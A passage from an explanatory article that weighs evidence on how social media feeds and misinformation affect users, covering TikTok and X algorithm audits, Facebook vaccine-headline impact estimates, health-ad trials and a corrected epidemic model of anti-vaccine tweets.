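The one-in-four figure is the most useful of these because it is a share of everything recommended and uses the company's own standard. The times come from single accounts and may be far from typical. The 19-fold increase compares the same accounts earlier and later in the test, so it measures how the feed responds to a user, as the username ratio does.

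Academic audits have tested whether a younger stated age protects an account from harmful content. In *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok*, Xue, Corso and colleagues (2025) simulated passive and active users and collected more than 7,000 videos. Their preliminary results show minimal differences between the videos shown to adult and youth accounts. These results suggest that TikTok's age-based moderation has little effect, but also that the harmful content shown to youth accounts was not targeted at children.

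*Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (2026) covers accounts with user ages of 13, 16, 19 and 40 in France, Italy and Sweden. Each account scrolled its feed, searched for harmful topics and then scrolled again. An AI model labeled the videos, which cost about $49. Harmful videos made up 9 to 44 percent of the feed before the search and 35 to 56 percent of the search results. After the search, the share of harmful videos in the feed returned to its earlier level.

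Searching alone did not shift these feeds toward harmful content. The accounts in the 2022 test liked every relevant video, a much stronger signal than a search, which may explain why their feeds changed within minutes. Before any searches, the figures ranged from 9 to 44 percent, so an auditor who tested only one country and one age could have reported almost any level of harm in that range.

Priyadarshini (2026), in *TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat, and YouTube are failing kids with broken safety features*, reports that researchers checked 86 child safety features on the four platforms and found more than half of them broken, buried or missing. A broken filter may let harmful posts through, but the researchers did not measure how many such posts the feeds recommended.

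### "Not how people use the app"

TikTok disputed the results of the 2022 test covered in The Star's *TikTok boosts posts about eating disorders, suicide* (2022). The company said the researchers had skewed the results by not using the app as typical users do. It also said that a username should not affect the content an account receives.

The first complaint is partly right. Hardly anyone likes every video on one theme and skips everything else, and an account that does so gives the system an unusually clear signal of what to send. But some people in distress do engage heavily with such content. The Center points to Molly Russell, a 14-year-old British girl who died by suicide. She had liked, shared or saved 2,100 Instagram posts about suicide, self-harm or depression in six months, or about 12 a day. The test accounts with ordinary usernames liked around 55 videos in half an hour, although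 on a wider range of subjects.

The typical user is the wrong comparison for a test account if most of the harm falls on a few people. A test account can show what TikTok would recommend to someone who behaved the same way. Researchers need data from real users to find out how many people behave that way.

In a data donation, a volunteer downloads their history from a platform and gives it to researchers, or installs software that records what appears on the screen. The researchers remove identifying details, look up each post and label it. They can work out what share of the volunteer's feed was harmful and whether that share grew. European law gives people a right to a copy of their data, so researchers can do this without the company's help.

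Donated data come from real users, but they have other weaknesses. People who watch the most extreme content are rare and seldom volunteer. Volunteers also have existing preferences that the researchers did not choose and cannot fully observe. A viewing history lists what a person watched, but may leave out recommendations they ignored.

On YouTube, the two approaches gave conflicting impressions. Studies of real users' browsing found that people did not, on average, watch more radical content over time, and that those who watched it also looked for it elsewhere on the web, which suggests that their own preferences were responsible. Studies in which accounts blindly followed the recommendations found political bias in them, which suggests that the software was at least partly responsible. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues argue in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender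 system using counterfactual bots* (2023) that neither design can settle the question. Observing real users doesn't show what would have happened if they had followed the recommendations, and test accounts don't make the choices a real person would.

### Replaying a real person's history

Hosseinmardi and colleagues therefore ran both versions of the same viewer. They used browsing records from a panel of 87,988 Americans run by the ratings company Nielsen, and proceeded as follows:

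1. They took 120 consecutive YouTube videos that a real person had watched.
2. Four automated accounts, or bots, each watched the first 60, so that YouTube had the same history for all of them.
3. One bot went on to watch the person's next 60 videos. The other three chose from YouTube's recommendations instead. One always took the top video in the sidebar, one took a random video from the top 30 in the sidebar, and one took a random video from the top 15 on the homepage.
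4. The researchers scored the channels for political partisanship and compared what the bots had watched.

They define the viewer's preference as a subtraction:

preference = partisanship of the person's videos − partisanship of the recommended videos

A positive number means the person watched more partisan videos than they would have by only following recommendations. The researchers calculated this number for 125 viewing histories, many of them from heavy viewers of far-right channels, and repeated most of the runs because YouTube gives identical accounts different recommendations. On average, the number was positive for all three ways of following the recommendations, so following them led to more moderate videos than the real people had watched. The number was small for people who watched centrist channels and largest for the heaviest far-right viewers.

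In another experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to a moderate viewer's videos. Far-right recommendations disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 videos, but a few still appeared on the homepage after 90.

These results are about political content and may not carry over to vaccines or self-harm. They cover only desktop viewing on YouTube after its 2019 algorithm change, which the company said had cut watch time of borderline content and harmful misinformation by 50 to 70 percent. The bots also got through several months of viewing in two or three days.

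A more basic problem with using these results to judge the algorithm is that the experiment did not test what people would watch without recommendations. It compared a person who chooses among recommendations with a bot that chooses among them at random. Suppose that 3 of the 30 videos in a sidebar are vaccine-skeptical. The bot watches one of them 10 percent of the time, but a person who is drawn to them can choose one every time. Subtracting the bot's rate from the person's counts the whole difference as preference, even if the person would never have found those videos without the sidebar. Recommendations from years before the 120 videos may also have shaped the viewer's tastes.

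Even so, comparing accounts with the same history is clearly better than comparing accounts with different histories. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) applies a similar method to TikTok, using cloned accounts in the mobile app, whereas most earlier audits used the website. The researchers could press a control such as "Not Interested" on one clone and see how its feed diverged from those of the others.

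### AI agents on X

X is unusually convenient to audit because users can switch from the ranked "For You" feed to the chronological "Following" feed, which serves as a baseline. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, researchers had language models run 1,120 accounts for 24 days after the start of voting day in the 2024 US election. Each model played one of 14 personas based on census data and a survey of political types. It read the posts and decided whether to like them, follow their authors, read the replies or move on.

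Across more than 200,000 post views, the ranked feed contained more toxic, polarizing, political and right-leaning content than the chronological feed. It did not significantly amplify left-leaning content overall, and it showed less of that content to accounts with right-leaning personas than the chronological feed did.

This setup also makes it possible to vary what the platform knows about a user while the user's behavior stays the same. Each persona had 80 accounts, which the researchers randomly assigned to a standard profile or to one with a different age, gender or location. They estimated:

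Δ = E[Y | s₁, π] − E[Y | s₀, π]

Here Y is an outcome such as the share of toxic posts, s₀ and s₁ are two versions of the profile, and π is the persona's behavior, which is the same for both versions. On average across the personas, changing the profile made little difference. But significant effects within single personas were about twice as common as expected by chance, and they went in both directions. The average effect can therefore be near zero even when the feed gets worse for one kind of user and better for another, which matters a great deal if only some users are vulnerable.

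AI agents partly address the complaint about unrealistic accounts, since they react to what a post says instead of following a script, but they are still not people. The researchers argue that a model's quirks cancel out when they compare accounts with the same persona. This reasoning works well for comparing profiles, but a feed also depends on what the account has liked, so real users could see a different overall level of toxic content. The chronological baseline is also flawed because agents could follow authors they had found in the ranked feed, whose posts would then appear in the chronological one.

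### Why misinformation spreads faster on X

An audit of this kind compares two feeds but does not show which part of the software causes the difference. In *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, Li and Gao (2026) rebuilt the algorithm that X published in 2023 and changed parts of it in a simulation calibrated with posts about the 2024 election.

Li and Gao trace the problem to the weighted sum at the end of the ranking. In 2023, a predicted reply was worth 13.5 points, a repost 1 and a like 0.5. A post predicted to get replies from 1 percent of viewers therefore got 0.135 points for those replies, the same as a post predicted to get no replies but likes from 27 percent of viewers would get for its likes. Li and Gao call this "engagement fungibility", meaning that quick reactions can substitute for slower ones such as replies.

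Posts that link to unreliable websites benefit because they depend more on quick reactions. Among posts with the same total engagement, replies made up 33.0 percent of engagement for posts linking to unreliable websites and 46.4 percent for posts linking to reliable ones. Li and Gao found that changing the weights did little to close the gap in exposure and sometimes widened it. Holding posts back until the model predicted enough replies and quotes narrowed the gap without reducing engagement on the simulated platform.

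X left its weights out of later code releases, but in August 2026 it published a new set in which a reply is worth 5.0. The formula is still additive, so the mechanism could still exist.

The explanation is plausible, but a simulation can't confirm that it accounts for what happens on the live site. Li and Gao also judged credibility by the website a post links to, and their posts were about an election. Replies are a doubtful sign of careful thought. A frightening story about a vaccine injury might attract hundreds of replies and easily pass their test.

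### From exposure to harm

Audit results for TikTok in particular go out of date quickly. *Seeking Help, Facing Harm* (2026), an audit of TikTok's mental health recommendations, cites earlier work that found that audits of the app reproduced poorly and their conclusions were short-lived. The 2026 audit's researchers publish only aggregate patterns, without the videos, logs or code, which protects the people in the videos but makes the labels hard for others to check.

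Even a perfectly reproducible audit would measure only exposure, because test accounts have no health outcomes to record. An audit can therefore help estimate the exposed share in the formula for the attributable fraction, but not the risk ratio.

An average lift doesn't determine how many people are exposed. In a feed of 200 posts a day, a lift of one percentage point means an average of two extra posts per user. The system could be showing two extra posts to everybody, or 200 to one user in a hundred. The first case is worse if a few exposures are enough to persuade someone, because it reaches a hundred times as many people. The second is much worse if the danger lies in a feed that contains nothing else, as critics of TikTok fear for depressed teenagers.

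## Persuasion experiments scaled up by how many people saw the content

A randomized persuasion experiment measures how content affects the people who see it, whereas an audit records what a feed shows them. If researchers also know how many people saw the content on a real platform, they can multiply that number by the average effect per person to estimate the total effect across the platform's users.

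Loomba and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind in *Measuring the impact of COVID-19 vaccine misinformation on vaccination intent* (2021). In September 2020, before any COVID-19 vaccine was available in the UK or the US, they asked about 4,000 people in each country whether they would take one. They then showed most of them misinformation that had recently circulated online, showed the rest factual posts, and asked again. Among people who had said they would definitely accept a vaccine, the misinformation lowered that intent by 6.2 percentage points in the UK and 6.4 in the US, relative to the factual posts.

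This is good evidence that false claims can lower people's intentions to get vaccinated, which the poll behind the Canadian death toll could not provide. But part of the gap may come from the factual posts encouraging people. The researchers also chose what everyone saw, and Heidi Larson, who co-wrote the study, acknowledges in Imperial College London's *Exposure to misinformation could make people refuse a COVID-19 vaccine* that it "can't replicate a real-world social media platform environment". Most importantly, the experiment did not measure how many people see such claims outside the study, and even a frightening claim does little harm if hardly anyone sees it.

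### From 130 headlines to 13,206 links

Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand combined measures of persuasion and reach in *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook* (2024). They began with two survey experiments on a total of 18,725 Americans. VaccineNation's *Study investigates Facebook vaccine misinformation* describes the experiments in some detail.

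The 8,603 participants in the first experiment answered questions about their willingness to get a COVID-19 vaccine. Each then saw either a neutral post or one of 40 items that fact-checkers had debunked, and answered the questions again. A single false item lowered vaccination intentions by 1.5 percentage points on average. The effect did not vary significantly with people's age, gender, party, vaccination status or earlier intentions. Some items had much larger effects than others, and being false was not enough on its own to make an item persuasive.

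In the second experiment, the researchers used the same method to test 90 vaccine articles that people had shared widely on Facebook, this time with 10,122 participants. Separate raters judged how surprising, plausible and familiar each headline was, which party it favored, and whether it suggested that the vaccine was harmful or helpful to health. Only the rating of harm or helpfulness consistently predicted a headline's effect. False headlines lowered intentions more than true ones, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for perceived harm. Whether a headline came from a mainstream site or a low-quality one also made no significant difference.

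The researchers then identified 13,206 links about the vaccine that were published in the first three months of 2021 and shared publicly more than 100 times. They had tested only 130 headlines, about 1 percent of that number. For the rest, they predicted the effect with a model built on crowd ratings and language-processing software. The estimate for Facebook as a whole therefore depends heavily on how well perceived harm predicts persuasion for untested headlines.

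### Multiplying by views

Facebook had released data on how many people viewed each link. Weighting the predicted effects by those views gives the average change in intentions per user:

impact per user = Σ (viewsⱼ × effectⱼ) / users

Here viewsⱼ is the number of views of link j, effectⱼ is the predicted change in intention from one view, and users is the number of Facebook users in the US, about 233 million.

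Links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation received 8.7 million views, according to CIDRAP. If every view lowered intentions by 1.5 points, the average in the first experiment, the formula gives 8.7 million × 1.5 / 233 million = 0.056 points per user. This is close to the 0.05 that Allen, Watts and Rand got by predicting each link's effect separately.

For unflagged vaccine-skeptical links, the estimate was 2.28 points, 46 times the estimate for flagged links. Flagged links were more persuasive per view, but they accounted for only 0.3 percent of the 2.7 billion views of vaccine links. Links to all sites rated low-credibility accounted for 5.1 percent.

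One *Chicago Tribune* story, headlined "A healthy doctor died two weeks after getting a COVID vaccine", received 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links together. The article said the cause of death was uncertain, but MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) notes that most people who see a headline on social media never click on it. If the headline lowered vaccination intentions by one point per view (an invented figure), the story would have done nearly five times as much damage as all the flagged misinformation.

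The ratio of 46 is more reliable than either of the numbers used to calculate it, because an error that affects all links by the same proportion cancels out. For example, if headlines are half as persuasive in a feed as in a survey, both numbers halve and the ratio stays the same.

The 2.28 points are also a gross figure, because the researchers added up the effects of only the links that increased hesitancy (Iyer, 2024, *Reviewing New Science on Social Media, Misinformation, and Partisan Assortment*). The sum leaves out the other vaccine links, many of which presumably reassured people. The estimate compares Facebook with and without the skeptical links, so it does not show that vaccine news on Facebook lowered vaccination intentions overall.

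Counting only the links predicted to be harmful can also inflate the total. Suppose a thousand links have no effect, but the model's errors make half of them look slightly harmful and half slightly helpful. The sum would include only the half that look harmful, adding harm that never happened.

### Why the estimate does not isolate the ranking

The view counts depend on what publishers wrote, what users followed and shared, what Facebook removed, and how its software ranked the rest. Multiplying the counts by persuasive effects does not separate these causes, so the result estimates the effect of a type of content rather than the effect of the ranking.

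Ranking reduced the harm from the flagged links. Allen, Watts and Rand attribute the links' low exposure to "some combination of low baseline user viewership and explicit downranking by Facebook". The 0.05 points are the effect that remained after Facebook had pushed these links down the feed, so the 46-fold gap does not show that fact-checking was a waste of effort. With about 400 million views instead of 8.7 million, the flagged links would have done as much damage as the unflagged ones.

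To estimate the effect of the ranking, researchers would also need to know how many views each link would have received under a stated alternative:

effect of ranking per user = Σ ((viewsⱼ − alternative viewsⱼ) × effectⱼ) / users

If the alternative is a chronological feed, the ranking's effect depends on how many views that feed would have given the skeptical links. If each link would have received 90 percent of its actual views, the ranking accounts for 0.23 of the 2.28 points. If each would have received 110 percent, the ranking prevented a further loss of 0.23 points. Either is possible, because many people follow newspapers on Facebook and their friends' reshares would also have appeared in a chronological feed.

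Facebook's attempts to suppress anti-vaccine content also show that the company's decisions do not fully determine how many views content gets. *The efficacy of Facebook's vaccine misinformation policies and architecture* (2023) found that the company removed some of this content, but overall engagement with it did not fall.

### From 2.28 points to 3 million vaccinations

A loss of 2.28 points across 233 million users amounts to about 5.3 million lost intentions. Because participants answered a set of questions about their willingness, that total could mean that 5.3 million people changed their minds or that a much larger number each became slightly less willing.

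The researchers estimated that about 3 million more Americans could have been vaccinated without the skeptical content. MIT Sloan calls the analysis exploratory, and Allen calls the figure a "back-of-the-envelope estimate" in Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024).

Turning 5.3 million intentions into 3 million vaccinations requires a rate of roughly 0.57 vaccinations per intention. *Digital Public Health Interventions at Scale* (Athey, Grabarz and colleagues, 2022) compared survey answers about vaccines with vaccination rates in 2,710 US counties. Where 10 more people in every 100 gave positive answers, about 6 more in every 100 were vaccinated. That is a similar rate, 0.6, and would give 3.2 million vaccinations.

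But counties with more willing residents may also have older residents or more clinics. Comparing counties therefore cannot show how vaccinations change when a headline makes the same people less willing, which the calculation requires. Athey and colleagues, who used the rate to estimate how many vaccinations health advertising had produced, acknowledge this problem. They note that the rate would be misleading if an ad's effect was very short-lived, or if people who were close to getting vaccinated faced other barriers.

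People retelling the result tend to lose the distinction between intending to get vaccinated and getting vaccinated. Iyer summarizes the unflagged content as lowering "vaccination rates" by just over 2 percent. In Walsh's *Study shows impact of misleading headlines from mainstream news*, Allen herself says that people who saw the content were 2.3 percentage points "less likely to get vaccinated", and that the number of preventable deaths would be "relatively large". The experiments measured only intentions, and the 2.3 points are an average over all US users, whether or not they saw the content.

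### Whether the effects add up and last

The formula gives a person's tenth skeptical headline the same weight as the first. This matters because US users saw nearly 12 vaccine links each on average, and some must have seen many more. Suppose that one headline lowers a person's intention to get vaccinated by one point and that each further headline has half the effect of the one before. Someone who sees ten headlines then loses only about two points, but the formula gives ten, the same total as for ten people who see one headline each.

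Each participant in Allen, Watts and Rand's experiments saw a single item, so the results cannot show how quickly the effect shrinks with repeated exposure. The effect could also grow at first, since repeated claims seem truer.

The effects also have to last, but participants gave their second set of answers right after seeing the headline. In early 2021, many younger Americans could not yet get an appointment, so a headline they saw in January could prevent their vaccination only if it kept them hesitant for months. It could also have only delayed the vaccination.

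Another difference is that survey participants have to look at the headline, while Facebook users can scroll past it. This difference can be large, judging by a trial of text-message reminders described in *Video-based messages to reduce COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy and nudge vaccination intentions*. Only 21 percent of patients who were offered a two-minute video about the vaccine watched it.

A feed also shows skeptical headlines disproportionately to people who already distrust vaccines, and their intention to get vaccinated might already be too low to fall further. In the first experiment, the effect did not depend significantly on people's earlier intentions, which makes this somewhat less of a concern.

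The table shows how much the estimate shrinks if some of these assumptions are wrong. The reductions are invented, and each row includes the reductions from the rows above it.

| Assumption | Vaccinations lost |
|---|---|
| 5.3 million lost intentions, 0.6 vaccinations per intention | 3.2 million |
| A view in a feed has half the effect of a view in a survey | 1.6 million |
| Half of the effect fades before the person can get a dose | 0.8 million |
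| Repeat views count for less, which halves the total again | 0.4 million |

Allen, Watts and Rand's estimate leaves out videos, photos and text posts because the Facebook data cover only links. This omission lowers the total, possibly by a lot, and they argue that it makes their estimate a lower bound. But that is true only if the other assumptions hold, and most of those raise the estimate.

### Stated intentions and actual vaccinations

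Few researchers have measured both intentions and actions, so it is hard to check whether one leads to the other. *The Effectiveness of Interventions for Increasing COVID-19 Vaccine Uptake*, a systematic review, covers 39 studies, of which 32 measured intentions and only 7 measured behavior. Newer work often has the same limitation. *Digital Health Communication and Vaccine Confidence in Mexico* (2026), an analysis of five advertising campaigns on Facebook and Instagram, covers changes in attitudes but not vaccinations.

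A message that makes more people say they intend to get vaccinated may not lead more people to do it, even though people who state that intention are much more likely to get vaccinated. When researchers have measured the same message's effect on both intentions and vaccinations, the results have sometimes disagreed. Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Behavioural nudges increase COVID-19 vaccinations*, took reminders they had sent to patients and tested them on 3,181 people online. A video slightly increased the online participants' stated interest in getting vaccinated, but adding it to a text message did not further increase vaccinations among patients. Telling people to "claim" their dose raised vaccinations among patients but not stated intentions online.

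Saccardo, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Field testing the transferability of behavioural science knowledge on promoting vaccinations*, repeated the test with COVID-19 boosters in three trials covering 314,824 patients of a California health system. One trial tested messages that corrected misconceptions, such as who was eligible. These messages raised people's intentions to get a booster in an online experiment, but did not detectably increase booster uptake compared with a simple reminder.

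A reminder is very different from a frightening headline. Someone who becomes more willing to get vaccinated still has to book an appointment and turn up, while someone who becomes less willing only has to do nothing. Reducing people's willingness might therefore change their behavior more reliably than increasing it. These trials show that the conversion rate is uncertain, but not that it is close to zero for skeptical content.

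### Health advertising in real feeds

Public health organizations have paid for many ads promoting vaccination, and Facebook's software can show an ad to a random selection of users. Trials that use this feature test persuasion in the feed itself, where people can scroll past the ad. It would be unethical to run the reverse experiment by showing vaccine scare stories to millions of people and counting the infections.

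Athey and colleagues analyzed 819 such experiments on Facebook and Instagram. The 174 organizations behind them spent $39.4 million and reached 2.1 billion people between December 2020 and November 2021. Whenever one of the ads was about to appear in someone's feed, the software randomly showed it or held it back. Some users from each group received a one-question poll 4 to 48 hours later.

The ads raised the share of positive answers by 0.55 percentage points on average, from a baseline of 55.7 percent. Almost no single campaign could have detected an effect that small. Only 99 of the 819 experiments gave a significant result at the 10 percent level, and chance alone would produce about 82. But across 2.1 billion people, an increase of 0.55 points means about 11.6 million changed answers.

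The largest effect, 1.23 points, was on a factual question about knowing how to get a vaccine. The effect on willingness to be vaccinated, the outcome closest to the one in Allen, Watts and Rand's experiments, was 0.10 points and not significant. The data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 0.7 points to a gain of about 0.9. One of the four authors was an employee of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, another was a contractor there, and Athey had received research funding from the company.

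*Effects of a large-scale social media advertising campaign on holiday travel* (Breza, Stanford and colleagues, 2021) also measured infections. Before Thanksgiving and Christmas 2020, doctors and nurses recorded 20-second videos asking people to stay home. The researchers randomly chose which zip codes got the videos as Facebook ads, covering 75 percent of zip codes in some counties and 25 percent in others. The ads reached about 12 million users at Thanksgiving and 23 million at Christmas, with an average of around three ads per user.

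In the counties with more ads, the distance people traveled in the three days before the holidays fell by about one percentage point relative to the other counties. The share of people who left home on the holiday itself did not change. Over the two weeks starting five days after each holiday, COVID-19 infections were 3.5 percent lower (95 percent confidence interval 0.7 to 6.2 percent) in the zip codes that got the ads. The difference seems to have faded after that.

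Because the researchers counted infections among all residents, the result includes people who never saw the ads but avoided infection because others saw them. This addresses part of the interference problem in comparing viewers with non-viewers. The interval is wide, and the effect at Thanksgiving alone was not significant, but the result is direct experimental evidence that a few short posts in a feed can change how many people fall ill.

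Much of the same team then tried the approach on vaccination and found no effect. In *The impact of large-scale social media advertising campaigns on COVID-19 vaccination* (2023), Ho, Breza and colleagues ran video ads by doctors and nurses in randomly chosen areas of the US and France in the winter of 2021–2022. The ads reached 17.8 million users in the US and 11.5 million in France. Some ads asked viewers to encourage their friends to get vaccinated, but only seven of the users reached signed up as "vaccine ambassadors".

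The trial was large enough for Ho and colleagues to rule out an increase in first doses of more than 0.16 percentage points in the US and 0.021 in France. If vaccinations fall by 0.6 points for each point of lost intention, a 2.28-point loss of intention would reduce vaccinations among Facebook users by about 1.4 points, nearly nine times the US limit.

*Persuasive COVID-19 vaccination campaigns on Facebook and nationwide vaccination coverage* (Winters, Christie and colleagues, 2023) also found no effect from campaigns by UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, that reached more than 110 million users in Ukraine, India and Pakistan. The researchers first tested the ads on Facebook users and picked those that did best on attitude change and other measures. In Ukraine and India, they randomly assigned regions to get the ads, and the ads did not raise vaccination there. The Pakistani campaign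 had no control group, and its result is too imprecise to be informative.

Athey and colleagues cite one campaign that did work, a YouTube advertising experiment randomized by location in selected US counties, which produced additional vaccinations for about $1 each. The failed campaigns came late in the rollout. By the winter of 2021–2022, most adults in the US and France who were willing to be vaccinated had already had their doses, and Ho and colleagues suggest that the remaining people had firm opinions. The skeptical links that Allen, Watts and Rand studied circulated in the first three months of the American rollout, when many more people were undecided. The same headline could have prevented far more vaccinations in February 2021 than a year later, so the failed campaigns don't refute the estimate of 3 million. But they do make it risky to assume that a change in survey answers will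 be followed by a change in vaccination records.

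## Epidemic models that include exposure to anti-vaccine posts

Vaccination records can be used instead of survey answers. If vaccination slowed more in places where people saw more anti-vaccine posts, and nothing else explains the pattern, the difference gives an estimate of how many doses the posts prevented. An epidemic model can then estimate the infections and deaths that resulted from the missing doses.

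Most of these models extend the susceptible-infected-recovered (SIR) model. It sorts a population of N people into those who can still catch a disease (S), those who have it now (I), and those who have recovered or died (R). Three equations give the daily change in each group:

dS/dt = −β(I/N)S

dI/dt = β(I/N)S − ρI

dR/dt = ρI

Here β is the number of people an infected person would infect per day if everybody were susceptible, and ρ is the share of infected people who recover each day. Dividing β by ρ gives the basic reproduction number, R₀, the average number of people each early case infects. With β at 0.3 and ρ at 0.2, R₀ is 1.5 and the epidemic grows. If R₀ is below 1, the epidemic dies out. Vaccination slows an epidemic by moving people out of the susceptible group, S, before they catch the disease.

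### Adding vaccination and hesitancy

Bollenbacher, Menczer and Bryden (2024), three researchers at Indiana University's Observatory on Social Media, extended the SIR model to estimate how many people refused a COVID-19 vaccine because of posts on Twitter, now X. They call their version SIRVA. The equations for infected and recovered people stay the same, and the rest become:

dS/dt = −β(I/N)S − νS(1 − α)

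dV/dt = νS(1 − α)

dα/dt = γ(1 − α)

γ = γₚ + γₑE

V is the number of vaccinated people, and α is the share of susceptible people who are unwilling to be vaccinated. Each day, a share ν of the willing people get a dose. Willing people become unwilling at the rate γ = γₚ + γₑE, where γₚ covers every cause other than Twitter and E is exposure to anti-vaccine tweets. The whole estimate depends on γₑ, the effect of one unit of exposure.

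Nobody has daily records of how many people in a county are unwilling, so the researchers inferred α from the pace of vaccination. The rate ν can change every six weeks but is the same in every county, so in the model a county that vaccinates more slowly than the rest of the country must have more unwilling people. If its pace drops further after exposure rises, the fitted γₑ is positive. The 2024 version put γₑ at 0.21 (95 percent credible interval 0.16 to 0.26).

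In the equation for α, the unwilling share of susceptible people rises only when people change their minds, but it also rises when willing people get vaccinated. If a county has 100 susceptible people, 40 of them unwilling, and 30 of the other 60 get vaccinated, the unwilling share rises from 40 percent to 57 percent (40 of 70) without anyone changing their mind. The fitted rates have to account for this increase too. The national rate γₚ could account for it if every county had vaccinated at the same pace. Since they didn't, γₑ could include some of it.

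### Measuring exposure from retweets

The tweets came from CoVaxxy, a collection of posts about COVID-19 vaccines. About 10 percent of them could be matched to a US county, which left 26 million tweets from February 6 to August 9, 2021. A language model trained on 6,200 hand-labeled tweets classified 2.2 million of the 26 million as anti-vaccine.

The classifier labeled about 94 percent of 900 test tweets correctly, but a program that labeled every tweet "other" would have been right about 92 percent of the time. The classifier's F1 score, a more informative measure, was 0.74. This score combines the share of flagged tweets that really are anti-vaccine with the share of anti-vaccine tweets that the classifier finds. If the two shares are equal, about a quarter of the flagged tweets were mistakes and the classifier missed about a quarter of the anti-vaccine tweets.

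The measured amount of anti-vaccine content also depends on the definition. *Negative COVID-19 Vaccine Information on Twitter*, a content analysis of tweets from early 2021, found that less than 2 percent were anti-vaccine but 21 percent contained negative information about the vaccines. If the data missed half of the relevant tweets in every county, the SIRVA estimate would change little, because the fitted γₑ would double to compensate. The estimate would change more if the missing tweets reached different counties than the recorded tweets did.

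To estimate exposure, the researchers combined the tweets with a record of which counties retweeted which:

Eᵢ = (1 / Nᵢ) × (Σⱼ WᵢⱼTⱼ / Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ)

Nᵢ is the population of county i, Tⱼ is the number of anti-vaccine tweets from county j over the previous eight days, and Wᵢⱼ is the number of times users in county i retweeted COVID-19 tweets from county j. For example, if users in a county of 100,000 people retweeted COVID-19 tweets from county A 300 times and from county B 100 times, and 400 anti-vaccine tweets came from A and 80 from B, the weighted average is (300 × 400 + 100 × 80) / 400 = 320 tweets. Dividing by the population gives an exposure of 0.0032 tweets per resident.

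This is a rough substitute for views. A tweet that ten people saw has the same weight as one that ten million saw, and the weights count retweets of accurate posts too. Dividing by population is also odd, because a county of 10,000 people would have ten times the exposure per resident of a county of 100,000 with the same retweeting habits, even if users in both saw the same feed. When anti-vaccine tweets increased nationally around July 4, 2021, measured exposure would therefore have risen most steeply in small counties. If vaccination also slowed more in small counties that summer, for any reason, the model could attribute the slowdown to Twitter.

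### The checks for confounding

The researchers took several steps to separate the effect of tweets from other influences. They gave each county its own starting level of hesitancy, so that long-standing distrust of vaccines would not be attributed to Twitter. The term γₚ allowed hesitancy to change nationwide over time. Because hesitant people may seek out anti-vaccine tweets, the researchers also included an arrow from hesitancy to exposure in their causal diagram, and adjusted for the previous day's hesitancy when they calculated the effect.

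They then tested whether the exposure measure reflected something other than Twitter. The retweet network did not correlate with Facebook friendships between counties, so rumors on Facebook are less likely to explain the result. When they shuffled the exposure figures among counties, the link with hesitancy disappeared. A version of the model in which hesitancy also spread by word of mouth within a county gave similar results.

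The shuffling test shows that the result depends on which county had which exposure, but not that exposure was the cause, because shuffling would also break a link that local politics had produced. Suppose officials in one county start attacking the vaccines in June. Residents retweet more anti-vaccine posts and fewer of them get vaccinated, even if no tweet changes anyone's mind. The county's starting level of hesitancy doesn't capture a change in June, and γₚ is the same for every county, so the model attributes the drop to exposure. A local television station or a popular pastor could have the same effect.

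Local differences in vaccine supply cause a similar problem, because a county whose clinics have closed looks the same in the model as one whose residents have lost interest in vaccination. Bollenbacher and colleagues acknowledge that they did not adjust for vaccine availability, and assume that nothing important affected both availability and exposure to anti-vaccine tweets. That may be true of a national shortage of doses, but a county government hostile to vaccines could both run fewer clinics and encourage the tweets.

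The researchers also report that SIRVA predicted held-out data better than a version without hesitancy, by more than two standard errors. This comparison shows only that hesitancy matters. To test the role of Twitter, they would have to compare SIRVA with a version that keeps hesitancy and sets only γₑ to zero.

County averages also cannot show whether the people who refused vaccination were the people who saw the tweets, even if vaccination fell in every county with high exposure. Many residents of a typical county never used Twitter. Some of them could have refused because of a claim they heard from a neighbor who did, and those refusals would belong in the estimate, but others could have heard the claim on the radio, and county averages cannot separate the two groups.

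### From 430 deaths to 8

*Effects of antivaccine tweets on COVID-19 vaccinations, cases, and deaths* (2026), a peer-reviewed article, estimates that anti-vaccine tweets led about 14,000 Americans to refuse vaccination in roughly six months. The 2024 preprint put the number at about 750,000. The researchers lowered that figure in a 2025 revision of the preprint, in which they thank the reviewers for finding an error.

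| | 2024 preprint | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of exposure on hesitancy (γₑ) | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Refusals | 750,000 | 14,086 |
| Additional cases | 29,000 | 545 |
| Additional deaths | 430 | 8 |

The estimated number of refusals fell by a factor of 53. The change in γₑ accounts for a factor of only about 1.2, so the data still show nearly the same link between exposure and hesitancy. The remaining factor of about 46 comes from the step that turns this link into a number of people, the model's equation 8. In the 2024 version, it reads:

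average treatment effect ≈ −E[νSγₑ(1 − α)]

In this equation, E[·] means an average over counties and dates, not exposure. The equation gives the change in daily vaccinations per additional unit of exposure, and the 2024 result was −757. The correction changed how this effect scales with population.

The scaling matters because S in the 2024 equation is a number of people, which is far larger in Los Angeles than in a rural county. The researchers averaged the effect over all counties, weighted by population, and then multiplied that average by each county's exposure. Suppose one county has 10,000 people, another has a million, and one unit of exposure reduces the number of vaccinations in each by 0.1 percent of its population. The true reductions are 10 and 1,000. The weighted average is about 990, so applying it to the small county makes the estimated reduction there 99 times too large.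 Using shares of the population instead of numbers of people avoids this problem.

The credible interval for the estimate of 750,000 refusals ran from 572,000 to 926,000, but the corrected figure is about one-fortieth of the lower end. The interval did not reveal the mistake because such intervals measure only uncertainty about the parameters, assuming the equations are right.

The last step, from refusals to deaths, is simple. Bollenbacher and colleagues estimated that 57 of every 100,000 unvaccinated people died of COVID-19 during the period:

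14,086 × 57 / 100,000 = 8.03 deaths

The same calculation with 3,870 cases per 100,000 gives 545 cases. The 2024 text describes a further reduction, because vaccination would have prevented only about 93 percent of the cases and 94 percent of the deaths, but the published totals appear to omit this reduction. Applying it would give about 507 cases and 7.5 deaths.

### Next-day effects and lasting ones

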